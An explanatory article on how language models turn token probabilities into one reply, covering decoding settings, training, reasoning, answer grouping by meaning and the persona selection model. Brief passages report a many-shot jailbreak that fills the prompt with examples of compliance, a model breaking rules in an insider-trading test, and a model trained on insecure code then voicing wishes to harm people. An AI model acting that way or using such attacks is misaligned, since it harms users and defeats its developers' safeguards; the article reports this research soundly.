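# A language model's most likely answer and the other views it has learned

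## How a language model arrives at one answer

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt, the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce a reply by picking one of these continuations, and the reader usually sees only that one. Other replies appear when someone asks again or rewords the question. Seeing only one reply matters more on contested questions of politics, ethics or strategy, because there is no agreed answer to check the reply against and people tend to read it as the model's opinion.

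*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nuclear policy scenarios, running every prompt five times. In one crisis, the model had to recommend one of five courses of action, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended threatening conventional force in four runs and attacking with it in the fifth. Across all models, the five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options for each run, but the models picked each of the five positions about equally often, so the shuffling probably does not explain most of the disagreement.

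Rewording a question can also change the answer. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, with three paraphrases for each. Asked which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute, OpenAI's GPT-5 favored India overall but gave the opposite answer to at least one paraphrase, and the same happened with seven of the other eight models. They collected only one reply per paraphrase, so some of these reversals may be the kind of run-to-run variation seen with Llama. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, repeated each prompt five times and changed only loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". These changes reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of question pairs for models with downloadable parameters and in 4.2% for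 closed commercial ones.

A single model can therefore give one answer by default, another in a fifth of repeated runs, and a third when the user rewords the question. It is then unclear which of these, if any, is the model's view. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a prompt, counting wordings with the same meaning as one answer. The modal answer is the one with the highest probability, and a minority answer is any other answer with a probability above zero.

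### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a token whose score is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable.

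The program then adds one token to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that "No" has probability 0.6 as the first token after some question, and that the marker that ends a reply has probability 0.5 after "No". The one-word reply "No" then has probability 0.3. Another 0.3 belongs to all the longer replies that begin with "No", many of which give the same answer in other words, and for this reason the most likely text and the most likely answer can differ.

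Every factor in the product depends on x. A model has no probability for an answer as such, only a probability under a particular prompt, and a small edit can matter a good deal. When Jensen and colleagues named North Korea as the state that had to decide, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses on average; with the United States in the same role the figure was 10%. (The difference need not be an error, since real states do follow different nuclear doctrines.)

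The prompt also includes text that the user never sees. Companies commonly place their own instructions ahead of the user's message, and the software between user and model may add more. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) measured the positions of ten models on moral dilemmas, on a scale from −1 to +1. One series of requests to Gemini 3 Flash went through a client program that added its own context. The positions in that series differed from those in direct requests by 0.335 on average, a sixth of the scale, and Huang excluded the series from the main results.

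### From probabilities to one reply

The model's computation ends with a list of probabilities for the next token. Choosing a token from the list is a separate step called decoding, and whoever runs the model sets the rule for it.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. Sampling throws a dart at the line, and greedy decoding takes the longest piece. If the most probable token has probability 0.45, sampling picks it in 45% of draws and greedy decoding picks it every time, so greedy output doesn't show how probable the other tokens were. Greedy decoding also tends to produce flat text that falls into repetitive loops, which is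 one reason chat services usually sample.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the adjusted probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The same result comes from raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Take a question with three possible one-token answers whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and division by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, and the square roots rescale to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

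| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance of seeing the third answer at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (greedy decoding) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 66% |

The ranking is the same in every row because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. Temperature changes how often a minority answer appears but not which answer is most likely. This is strictly true only when each answer is a single token. When an answer can be worded in many ways, temperature acts on each token in turn, and the total probabilities of whole answers can shift in ways that change their ranking.

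Temperature can have a large effect on measured behavior. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a test using a published insider-trading scenario, with 300 samples per model at each temperature. One model's rate of rule-breaking varied by up to 48 percentage points across temperatures, compared with 3 to 10 points between repeated batches at a fixed temperature. Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, refused at every temperature tested. In practice, an answer with almost no probability stays rare at any temperature. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. Huang notes that the interfaces to reasoning models reject any value other than the default of 1.

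Sampling can pick a token that makes no sense in context, because every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability. Tens of thousands of tokens may be nonsensical at a given step. If they together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-p sampling removes these unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, commonly between 0.9 and 0.95. It then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from that set. Aboulalaâ describes it as the default in deployed chat systems.

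Top-p can suppress minority answers more severely than temperature because it can remove them entirely. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p = 0.9, the first two answers already reach the threshold, so top-p removes the third and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. The third answer will then never appear, however many times the model is run. Programs conventionally apply temperature first, so temperature can change which answers top-p removes. At T = 2, the first two answers have a combined probability of only 0.81, so top-p keeps the third at the same threshold.

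### How training sets the probabilities

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they take a very large body of text, cut it into blocks of perhaps a few thousand tokens, and adjust the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6. Minimizing the average penalty is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation in statistics. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If six in ten writers answer a question one way and four in ten the other, a model that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that assigns 0.99 to the majority answer has an average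 penalty of 1.85. This stage produces a base model, in which a high probability means that a text is typical of what people write, not necessarily that it is correct.

A base model continues text and does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. Developers first train it on example replies, then let it produce replies of its own and reward the better ones, often according to a second model that predicts human preferences. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, give the formula for the distribution at which a common version of the reward stage aims:

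q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p is the distribution before the rewards are applied, r is the reward for reply y, β sets how close the result must stay to p, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, the second earns one more point of reward, and β is 0.5. The second answer's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the first, and the probabilities become 0.17 and 0.83. Unlike temperature, post-training can therefore change which answer is most likely. It also tends to narrow the range of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, for 57 of 100 combinations of a survey question and a described respondent, a post-trained model gave the identical answer in all 50 calls.

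### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long text, often hidden from the user, before they give an answer. The answer then depends on that text as well as on the prompt, and its probability is a sum over all the reasoning texts that the model might have written:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(reasoning | x) × P(answer | x, reasoning)

Suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts a model might write lead to a 0.99 probability of answering "yes", and the other 30% lead to a probability of 0.02. Overall, the probability of "yes" is about 0.70. But by the time the model answers, one answer has a probability close to 1, because the reasoning has already settled the matter. Most of the variation between runs comes from the earlier random draws that led into one line of reasoning rather than another.

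Whether reasoning changes the answer depends on the model and the question. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off tended to answer "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" about the same course of action. Turning reasoning on removed most of that inconsistency. Claude Opus 5's positions, which Huang measured with rating scales, shifted by only 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning. A model may also write no reasoning even when the setting is on, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 99.1% of calls at low effort.

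Nobody can list every reasoning text, so researchers estimate the sum by running the model many times and counting the answers. Five runs give only a rough estimate. A model that recommended the conventional threat half the time would still produce Llama's result, four threats and one other choice, in about one in six sets of five runs.

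## The most likely text and the most likely answer

To count the answers from repeated runs, researchers must decide which replies give the same answer. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question with "No" with probability 0.30, "Yes" with 0.25, "Yes, in most cases" with 0.20, "I think so" with 0.15, and vague replies with the remaining 0.10. The most likely reply is "No", but the replies that mean yes have a combined probability of 0.60.

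"Most likely" can refer to the next token, to a whole text, to the kind of text that sampling usually produces, or to a meaning. In this example the results differ:

| What "most likely" refers to | Result in the example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | "Yes" | 0.45 |
| The whole text | "No" | 0.30 |
| A sampled text | Varies from run to run, but usually means yes | 0.60 |
| The meaning | Yes | 0.60 |

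"Yes" is the most probable first token because two of the replies begin with it, so greedy decoding would write "Yes" and stop, although "No" is the more probable complete reply. Statisticians call the most probable outcome of a distribution its mode. Here the mode of the texts is "No", but the modal answer is yes when equivalent wordings are counted together.

### Why the most likely text can be untypical

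Finding the most probable whole text is difficult because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Welleck and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the simplest approximation. Beam search is a better one. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the most probable. It works well for translation, where the input largely determines the output. But Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned it because it produces short, bland or repetitive text.

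Part of the trouble with aiming for the most likely text is that it can be atypical. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) use the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. In 20 flips, the most likely sequence is all heads, which gives no sign that the coin can land tails. Its probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is about 160 times less likely, but there are 38,760 of them, and the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of about 53%.

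Information theory has a name for the sequences that one should expect to see. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, define the typical set as all sequences y of length T that satisfy

| −(1/T) × log₂ P(y) − H | < ε

where H is the entropy per symbol and ε is a small tolerance. For the coin, H is 0.88 bits per flip. A sequence with 14 heads has exactly this average surprisal, while the all-heads sequence has only 0.51 bits per flip. With ε = 0.1, the typical set for 20 flips consists of the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads. For 100 flips and the same ε it covers about 94% of the probability, and its share approaches 1 as the sequences get longer. The proof assumes a process that runs on indefinitely with stable statistics.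 Replies come to an end, so for them the typical set is only a guide, and for a one-word reply it has little use: if "yes" has probability 0.95, then the mode is also what one should expect to see.

Text that is typical of a model may not be typical of people. Ahmed and Singh show that a small error in a model's probabilities can, in the worst case, grow over a long text into a large mismatch in entropy, so plain sampling can become incoherent. Meister and colleagues respond by sampling only tokens whose surprisal is close to the average at that step. In their tests on summaries and stories, this produced text about as good as top-p sampling did, with fewer repetitions. Unlike temperature or top-p sampling, their rule can exclude the most probable token.

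### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found an extreme case in machine translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* describes a search that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can never raise the probability of a text, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Ordinary beam search had missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and that translation was often empty. Beam search had produced sensible translations partly because it missed these more probable empty ones.

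Many took this as evidence that the models were badly flawed, but Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the fault lay in judging a whole distribution by its mode. They drew 1,000 samples for each input sentence, without changing the probabilities, and checked whether the samples included the beam search output. On sentences held back from the training data, they did for 54.3% to 92.2% of inputs, depending on the language pair. On separate test sentences, the range was 44.3% to 49.3% for English and German, and only 4.8% to 8.4% for Nepali and Sinhala, for which the models had little training data. The output a user would have seen was often one that the model would produce less than once in 1,000 samples.

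The empty string was also rare. It appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test inputs, and for those inputs it appeared an average of 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. No other single translation was very common either. In Nepali-to-English translation, all 1,000 samples were different for 86.8% of the test sentences.

These results show that the beam search outputs were unrepresentative, not that they were bad. A single random sample scored worse on average, and Eikema and Aziz instead proposed drawing 30 samples and choosing the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. An empty string would not be chosen, because it resembles none of the other samples. On the test sentences, the method beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3 on a standard measure of overlap with a human translation) but scored lower for German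 (34.4 against 37.1).

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replied that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, and that the bad mode can be removed. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has probability ε/10. A bad text becomes the mode when ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the data exactly will have a bad text as its mode, even though sampling from it will produce a bad text only about once in a trillion draws. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad texts would need to make up more than a third of the data. When there are more good answers, each one is less probable, so a bad text needs less probability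 to become the mode.

One remedy is to exclude the degenerate outputs and take the most probable text among the rest. For example, given a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation model gave the empty string a probability of about 0.0004, more than any actual translation. Among outputs of exactly twelve tokens, the most probable was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 0.00007. Once the required length was long enough for a full sentence, the most probable text was nearly always fluent and on topic. The exact search was too slow beyond twelve tokens, so the evidence for longer texts comes from approximate searches.

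The same study also ran the exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, both post-trained versions of LLaMA. The drop makes sense because the post-training examples always contained a full reply. Empty modes were more common for open-ended requests than for factual questions with one answer, as expected from the argument about the number of good replies. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when a post-trained model's mode was not empty, it was usually of high quality.

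Similarly, suppose an assistant responds to a contested question with the same one-sentence refusal 5% of the time, and otherwise writes an essay that it words differently each time. The refusal is then by far its most likely text, even though 95% of its replies address the question.

Yoshida and colleagues also describe a case in which the mode is better than a sample. If a model misspells each word of a 100-word story with probability 0.1, the most probable version of a story has no errors, while a sample has ten on average and only about one in 38,000 has none. Searching for the mode removes scattered errors but is vulnerable to a single repeated one, while sampling is less vulnerable to the repeated error but leaves the scattered ones in.

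### Several wordings for one answer

In the opening example, "No" is the most likely text because there is one main way to say no and three ways to say yes. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so every wording of an answer takes probability from the other wordings of the same answer. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, even though the model's information about populations was the same.

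The effect matters whenever someone scores a fixed list of options by their probabilities, a common way to run multiple-choice tests. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that divides the probability of each option by its probability after a generic prompt:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

One way to correct for a phrase's rarity is to divide its probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt. For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the generic prompt is just "because". A rare phrase has a low probability after both prompts, so its rarity cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of story continuations.

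To show that competition between wordings was the cause, one experiment reversed the questions in a test of cause and effect, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of the options. The wording of an option then mattered far less. In the original direction, "it was 3 AM" was about 55 times as probable as "it was 3:30AM", but when reversed, the fixed sentence scored nearly the same after either one. Overall accuracy is weaker evidence, because plain probability scoring did better on the reversed questions for only four of the eight models and slightly worse for the largest (83.6% against 85.2%).

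Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the effect can change a result. They add up the probability that the model gives to texts outside the list. If this total is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the winner would stay the same even if the runner-up received all of it. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the other texts have 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the winner cannot change. In the opening example, a list of just "Yes" and "No" leaves 0.45 outside and a gap of 0.05, so the winner could change.

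An obvious fix is to print the options in the prompt and ask for a letter. Once the prompt included one solved example, this put nearly all the probability on the listed options in all six models tested. Accuracy rose for the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, but OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model were most accurate when the prompt left the options out. A high probability on the listed options mainly means that the model has picked up the format. On a broad knowledge test, showing models the options without any question raised the probability on those options from about 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12.

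For contested questions, there is no accuracy to check. A forced-choice prompt, which makes the model pick from a fixed list of answers, removes most of the competition between different wordings of the same answer. But the list is part of the prompt, so the resulting probabilities apply to that prompt, not to the open question a user would ask.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

The alternative is to let the model answer freely and sort the replies afterwards. Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed the usual procedure in 2023 and 2024, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes its steps. Researchers sample several answers to the same question and compare each answer in turn with the groups formed so far. A separate language model judges whether the new answer and a member of the group imply each other. If they do, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts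 a new one. The researchers then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over groups, which is low when one meaning dominates and high when the answers differ in meaning.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the rule, applying it with a small model trained to judge implication. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two ways to weigh the groups. One adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group, and the other counts the samples in each group. Counting doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

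*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic grouping methods with a human rater's groups and found that they agreed on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of answers. Requiring answers to imply each other is strict. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two correct descriptions of mammals ended up in different groups because one added "like humans and dogs".

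This strictness can do more damage with opinions than with facts. "Yes" is a stronger claim than "Yes, in most cases", and "I think so" is weaker than either. A strict judge could put the three in separate groups with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and "No" would again be the most probable answer at 0.30. A lenient judge would combine them and report yes at 0.60. Both reports would be accurate under their own definition of an answer, so a claim about a model's modal answer is incomplete unless it specifies how finely the researchers divided the answers. Lenient grouping makes sense for finding which side a model favors, but not for finding how confident or qualified its answers are, because it removes the differences between the three replies.

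### How the first token commits a reply to a side

The opening words of a longer reply can also settle which side the rest supports, because a text that begins with "No" usually continues with reasons for no. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on difficult yes/no questions. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's, so in those replies the models answered before writing any reasoning.

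A reader can easily assume that the answer was based on those reasons. If the opening "No" has a probability of 0.30, the user will get a confident argument for no in about three runs out of ten, and an equally confident argument for yes in other runs. The quality of the argument is therefore a poor guide to how probable its conclusion was. In models that reason before they answer, an early step in the reasoning can have the same effect as the opening word.

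Competition between wordings can also decide the first token. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its names had a combined probability of 0.50, split between the first tokens "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and a small remainder. Greedy decoding picked "Mos" (0.31), which begins a wrong answer, although the correct answer was more probable overall.

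Yeom and colleagues looked for such cases in the short factual answers of nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the model gave a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that fit the correct answer. The share rose with model size. These figures overstate how often a model had the right answer available, because in about 80% of these cases the reply began with a fitting token and went wrong later, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" covers both names, so it doesn't show how likely "Adam Smith" was. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up between 2.9% and 10.2% of the wrong answers.

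In large post-trained models, probability is mostly no longer split between wordings of the same answer, because post-training tends to make a model use one name for each answer. When such a model picks a wrong first token, it is usually because the wrong answer's token has an even higher probability than the correct answer's. In the Qwen models, the average probability of these wrong first tokens rose from 0.31 in the smallest post-trained model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models it stayed at about 0.30 at every size.

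### Which sense matters for a model's view

Someone who asks what a model thinks about a question usually wants the most probable meaning, and should also want to know its probability. Yes is the modal answer whether its probability is 0.60 or 0.99, but at 0.60 two users in five will get a different answer. The probability of the next token is a good substitute for the probability of a meaning only when the prompt restricts the answer to single tokens. A user gets a sampled text, and one sample is weak evidence about the distribution it came from. The most probable whole text matters least, because for answers longer than a phrase it may be a text that almost no user would see.

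Not all older findings apply to current assistants. The empty-string results come from translation systems and from models with at most 7 billion parameters. The fall from 70.7% to 7.7% after post-training suggests that empty modes are less common in today's assistants, though two small models are weak evidence. Competition between wordings is also less of a problem now for short answers and lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this competition could have changed the result in at most 5% of cases when they gave post-trained models a prompt with the options and two solved examples. For their strongest models, the correction that Holtzman and colleagues had proposed generally lowered accuracy.

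The arithmetic behind these findings also applies to current models. An assistant writing three paragraphs on a political dispute can word the same position in an enormous number of ways, and each exact text has a tiny probability. Two runs will rarely match word for word, even if the assistant takes the same side every time. Researchers therefore have to group replies of this length by meaning before they can say which answer is most likely.

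## Where the less likely answers come from

After researchers group a model's replies by meaning, each answer has a probability, but it isn't obvious what that probability represents. If an answer has a probability of 20%, the model may not know enough to settle the question, or the answer may be one of several equally good ones. The model may also be predicting that a fifth of the people who could be speaking would give that answer.

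Less likely answers can come from missing knowledge, as with the birth date of the economist Mark Bils. A model might give March 22, 1958 a probability of 0.20 and spread the rest over hundreds of other dates. Only one date can be right, and March 22 would probably be wrong even though it would be the model's most likely answer by a wide margin.

Suppose a user asks a model for one argument against the death penalty. Half of its answers might be about the risk of executing an innocent person, and a fifth about the cost of trials and appeals. The topic is contested, but this variation doesn't indicate doubt or disagreement, because a person can accept both arguments.

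*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the prediction of speakers with the question of whether Earth is flat or round. In a 2022 survey of American adults, 80% answered round, 10% answered flat and 10% were not sure. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the answers other than "round" a combined probability of 0.20 without lacking any knowledge. In one reply out of ten, it would assert that Earth is flat, perhaps with complete confidence. Its "I'm not sure" replies would also reflect the doubts of the people surveyed.

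Researchers often can't tell from the probability alone which explanation applies. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.20 when a user asks whether a 12-year-old should have a smartphone. The model may lack good evidence about the effects on children, both answers may be reasonable for different families, or a fifth of the parents who write about this online may say yes. A researcher would have to change the prompt to find out. If the model lacked evidence, adding the results of a large trial should concentrate the probability on one answer. Adding a clue about who is speaking should shift the probability if the model was predicting what different people would say. But the trial results could also act as a clue about the speaker, because certain kinds of writers are more likely to cite trials, so the two tests overlap.

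### What a probability is supposed to match

Wagner and Abend separate three distributions that researchers often treat as one. The completion distribution describes how texts continue, the event distribution describes how often things happen in the world, and the response distribution describes what a good reply would be. Their main example is a biased coin. Suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time, and that writers mention heads somewhat more often than it occurs:

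| Task | Distribution | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text about the toss | Completion | 0.70 (an invented figure) |
| Report how often the coin lands heads | Event | 0.60 |
| Guess the result of a toss | Response | 1.00 |

The last row follows from the aim of being right as often as possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads only 60% of the time is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model with this aim should therefore never say "tails", even though tails comes up 40% of the time.

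Two similar prompts can call for different distributions. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability that matches how often writers use it next. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should always answer "are", provided that is the most common continuation.

The argument is also a reason not to treat a reply's probability as the model's confidence. If March 22, 1958 is the best available guess, an accurate model should give that date every time, even if the date has only a 20% chance of being right. The model can express the doubt by adding that it is not sure. Wagner and Abend conclude that some published findings of "poor calibration" (a mismatch between the probability of an answer and how often it is correct) are unsurprising, since there was no reason to expect the two numbers to match.

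The share of writers who give an answer also doesn't equal the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose 101 writers each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a yes/no question. About 60% of them will give the right answer, but the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. Real writers copy one another and share mistakes, so taking the majority answer usually improves accuracy by less than this.

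The models described so far are ideal, and actual assistants fall somewhere between them. The setting β in the formula for the reward stage keeps the model close to its earlier distribution, so an answer that was common in the pre-training text can keep some probability even when another earns a higher reward.

### The model as a mixture of speakers

The prediction of speakers has a simple mathematical form. If x is the prompt and s stands for a possible speaker, then

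P(answer | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(answer | s, x)

Suppose that 80% of the people who might be speaking are of type A and say yes 90% of the time, while 20% are of type B and say yes 10% of the time. The probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of "no" is 0.26, of which type B contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. So type B speakers are a fifth of the total but account for about 69% of the probability of "no".

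Suppose the prompt also contains a cue, such as a phrase that type B speakers are ten times as likely to use as type A speakers. By Bayes' rule, the weights of the two types change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 2, which rescale to about 0.29 and 0.71. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.33.

| How many times likelier the cue is from type B | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Probability of "yes" |
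|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

The most likely answer has changed from yes to no, although the model has learned nothing new about the question and neither type has changed its answer. A single cue is enough to cause this if type B is more than four times as likely as the other type to produce it. Two independent cues are also enough if type B is slightly more than twice as likely to produce each one.

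A second question in the same conversation can distinguish this mixture from one undecided speaker who says yes 74% of the time, though a single reply cannot. Suppose each type says yes to the second question at the same rate as to the first. In the mixture, a "yes" to the first question makes type A more likely and raises the probability of a second "yes" to 88%, while a "no" lowers it to 35%. If the undecided speaker answers each question independently, the probability stays at 74% either way.

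Wagner and Abend use a version of this formula in which each "speaker" is a fixed rule for answering. A rule's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt given that rule. Developers can change the weights through rewards or example replies, and users can change them through the prompt, for example by including a few answered questions. *R²A* (2026) also divides a model's behavior into which speaker is selected and how that speaker acts. It adds that this division describes behavior and does not require separate parts inside the model.

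The formula alone proves very little, because one can write any set of probabilities as a mixture, if necessary by inventing one speaker for each answer. The idea is informative only if the same speakers help explain answers to many questions, or if researchers find traces of them inside the model.

### From simulated speakers to the persona selection model

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued early on that such speakers are more than a mathematical convenience. Models are trained only on text, without direct evidence of what the writers believed or wanted. But beliefs and goals affect what people write, so a model that infers them can predict the next word better. The paper surveyed findings that models represent some properties of the likely writer, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

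Such a speaker is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the text. The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) proposed that pre-training teaches models to simulate the personas in their training text, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) developed related ideas.

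Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, drew on this work to explain the behavior of AI assistants. Their post, published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, makes four main claims:

- Pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
- Post-training examples act as evidence about one persona, the Assistant, whose turns the model writes in a dialogue with a user. If an example has the Assistant reply y to x, versions of the Assistant that would say y gain weight and the others lose it.
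- The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so the prompt and random sampling continue to affect which version appears.
- The Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves, so the way to predict a reply is to ask what the Assistant would do.

The second claim describes the same calculation as with the cue, except that developers supply the evidence and its effect stays in the parameters. The third claim implies that one assistant can have minority answers because less likely versions of the Assistant would give them. It could also explain why a known attack works. The attack puts many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests in the prompt, and each example is further evidence for a version that complies.

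Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does. Post-training can teach new skills, and a model sometimes stops writing as the Assistant. For example, when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a long stretch of code, apparently because this kind of template placeholder normally appears inside a program.

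### Evidence for and against

The most striking evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. Researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and gave the number of US states as 38. On the persona account, training made the model give more weight to the kinds of people who would write such things. The wider change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this account if writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

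These explanations are weaker than predictions because they came after the results. If training on insecure code had changed nothing else, someone could have explained that by saying most people who write insecure code are merely careless. The bird result is harder to dismiss because few modern writers use those names.

Studies of models' internal activations provide separate evidence. Some activation patterns appear when a model processes text about sarcastic or secretive people, and adding these patterns artificially makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. Another study found a direction in the activations that tracks how much a persona resembles the Assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Assistants' use of phrases such as "our ancestors" is weak evidence by comparison, because they could have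 learned these phrases from human text without any model of a speaker.

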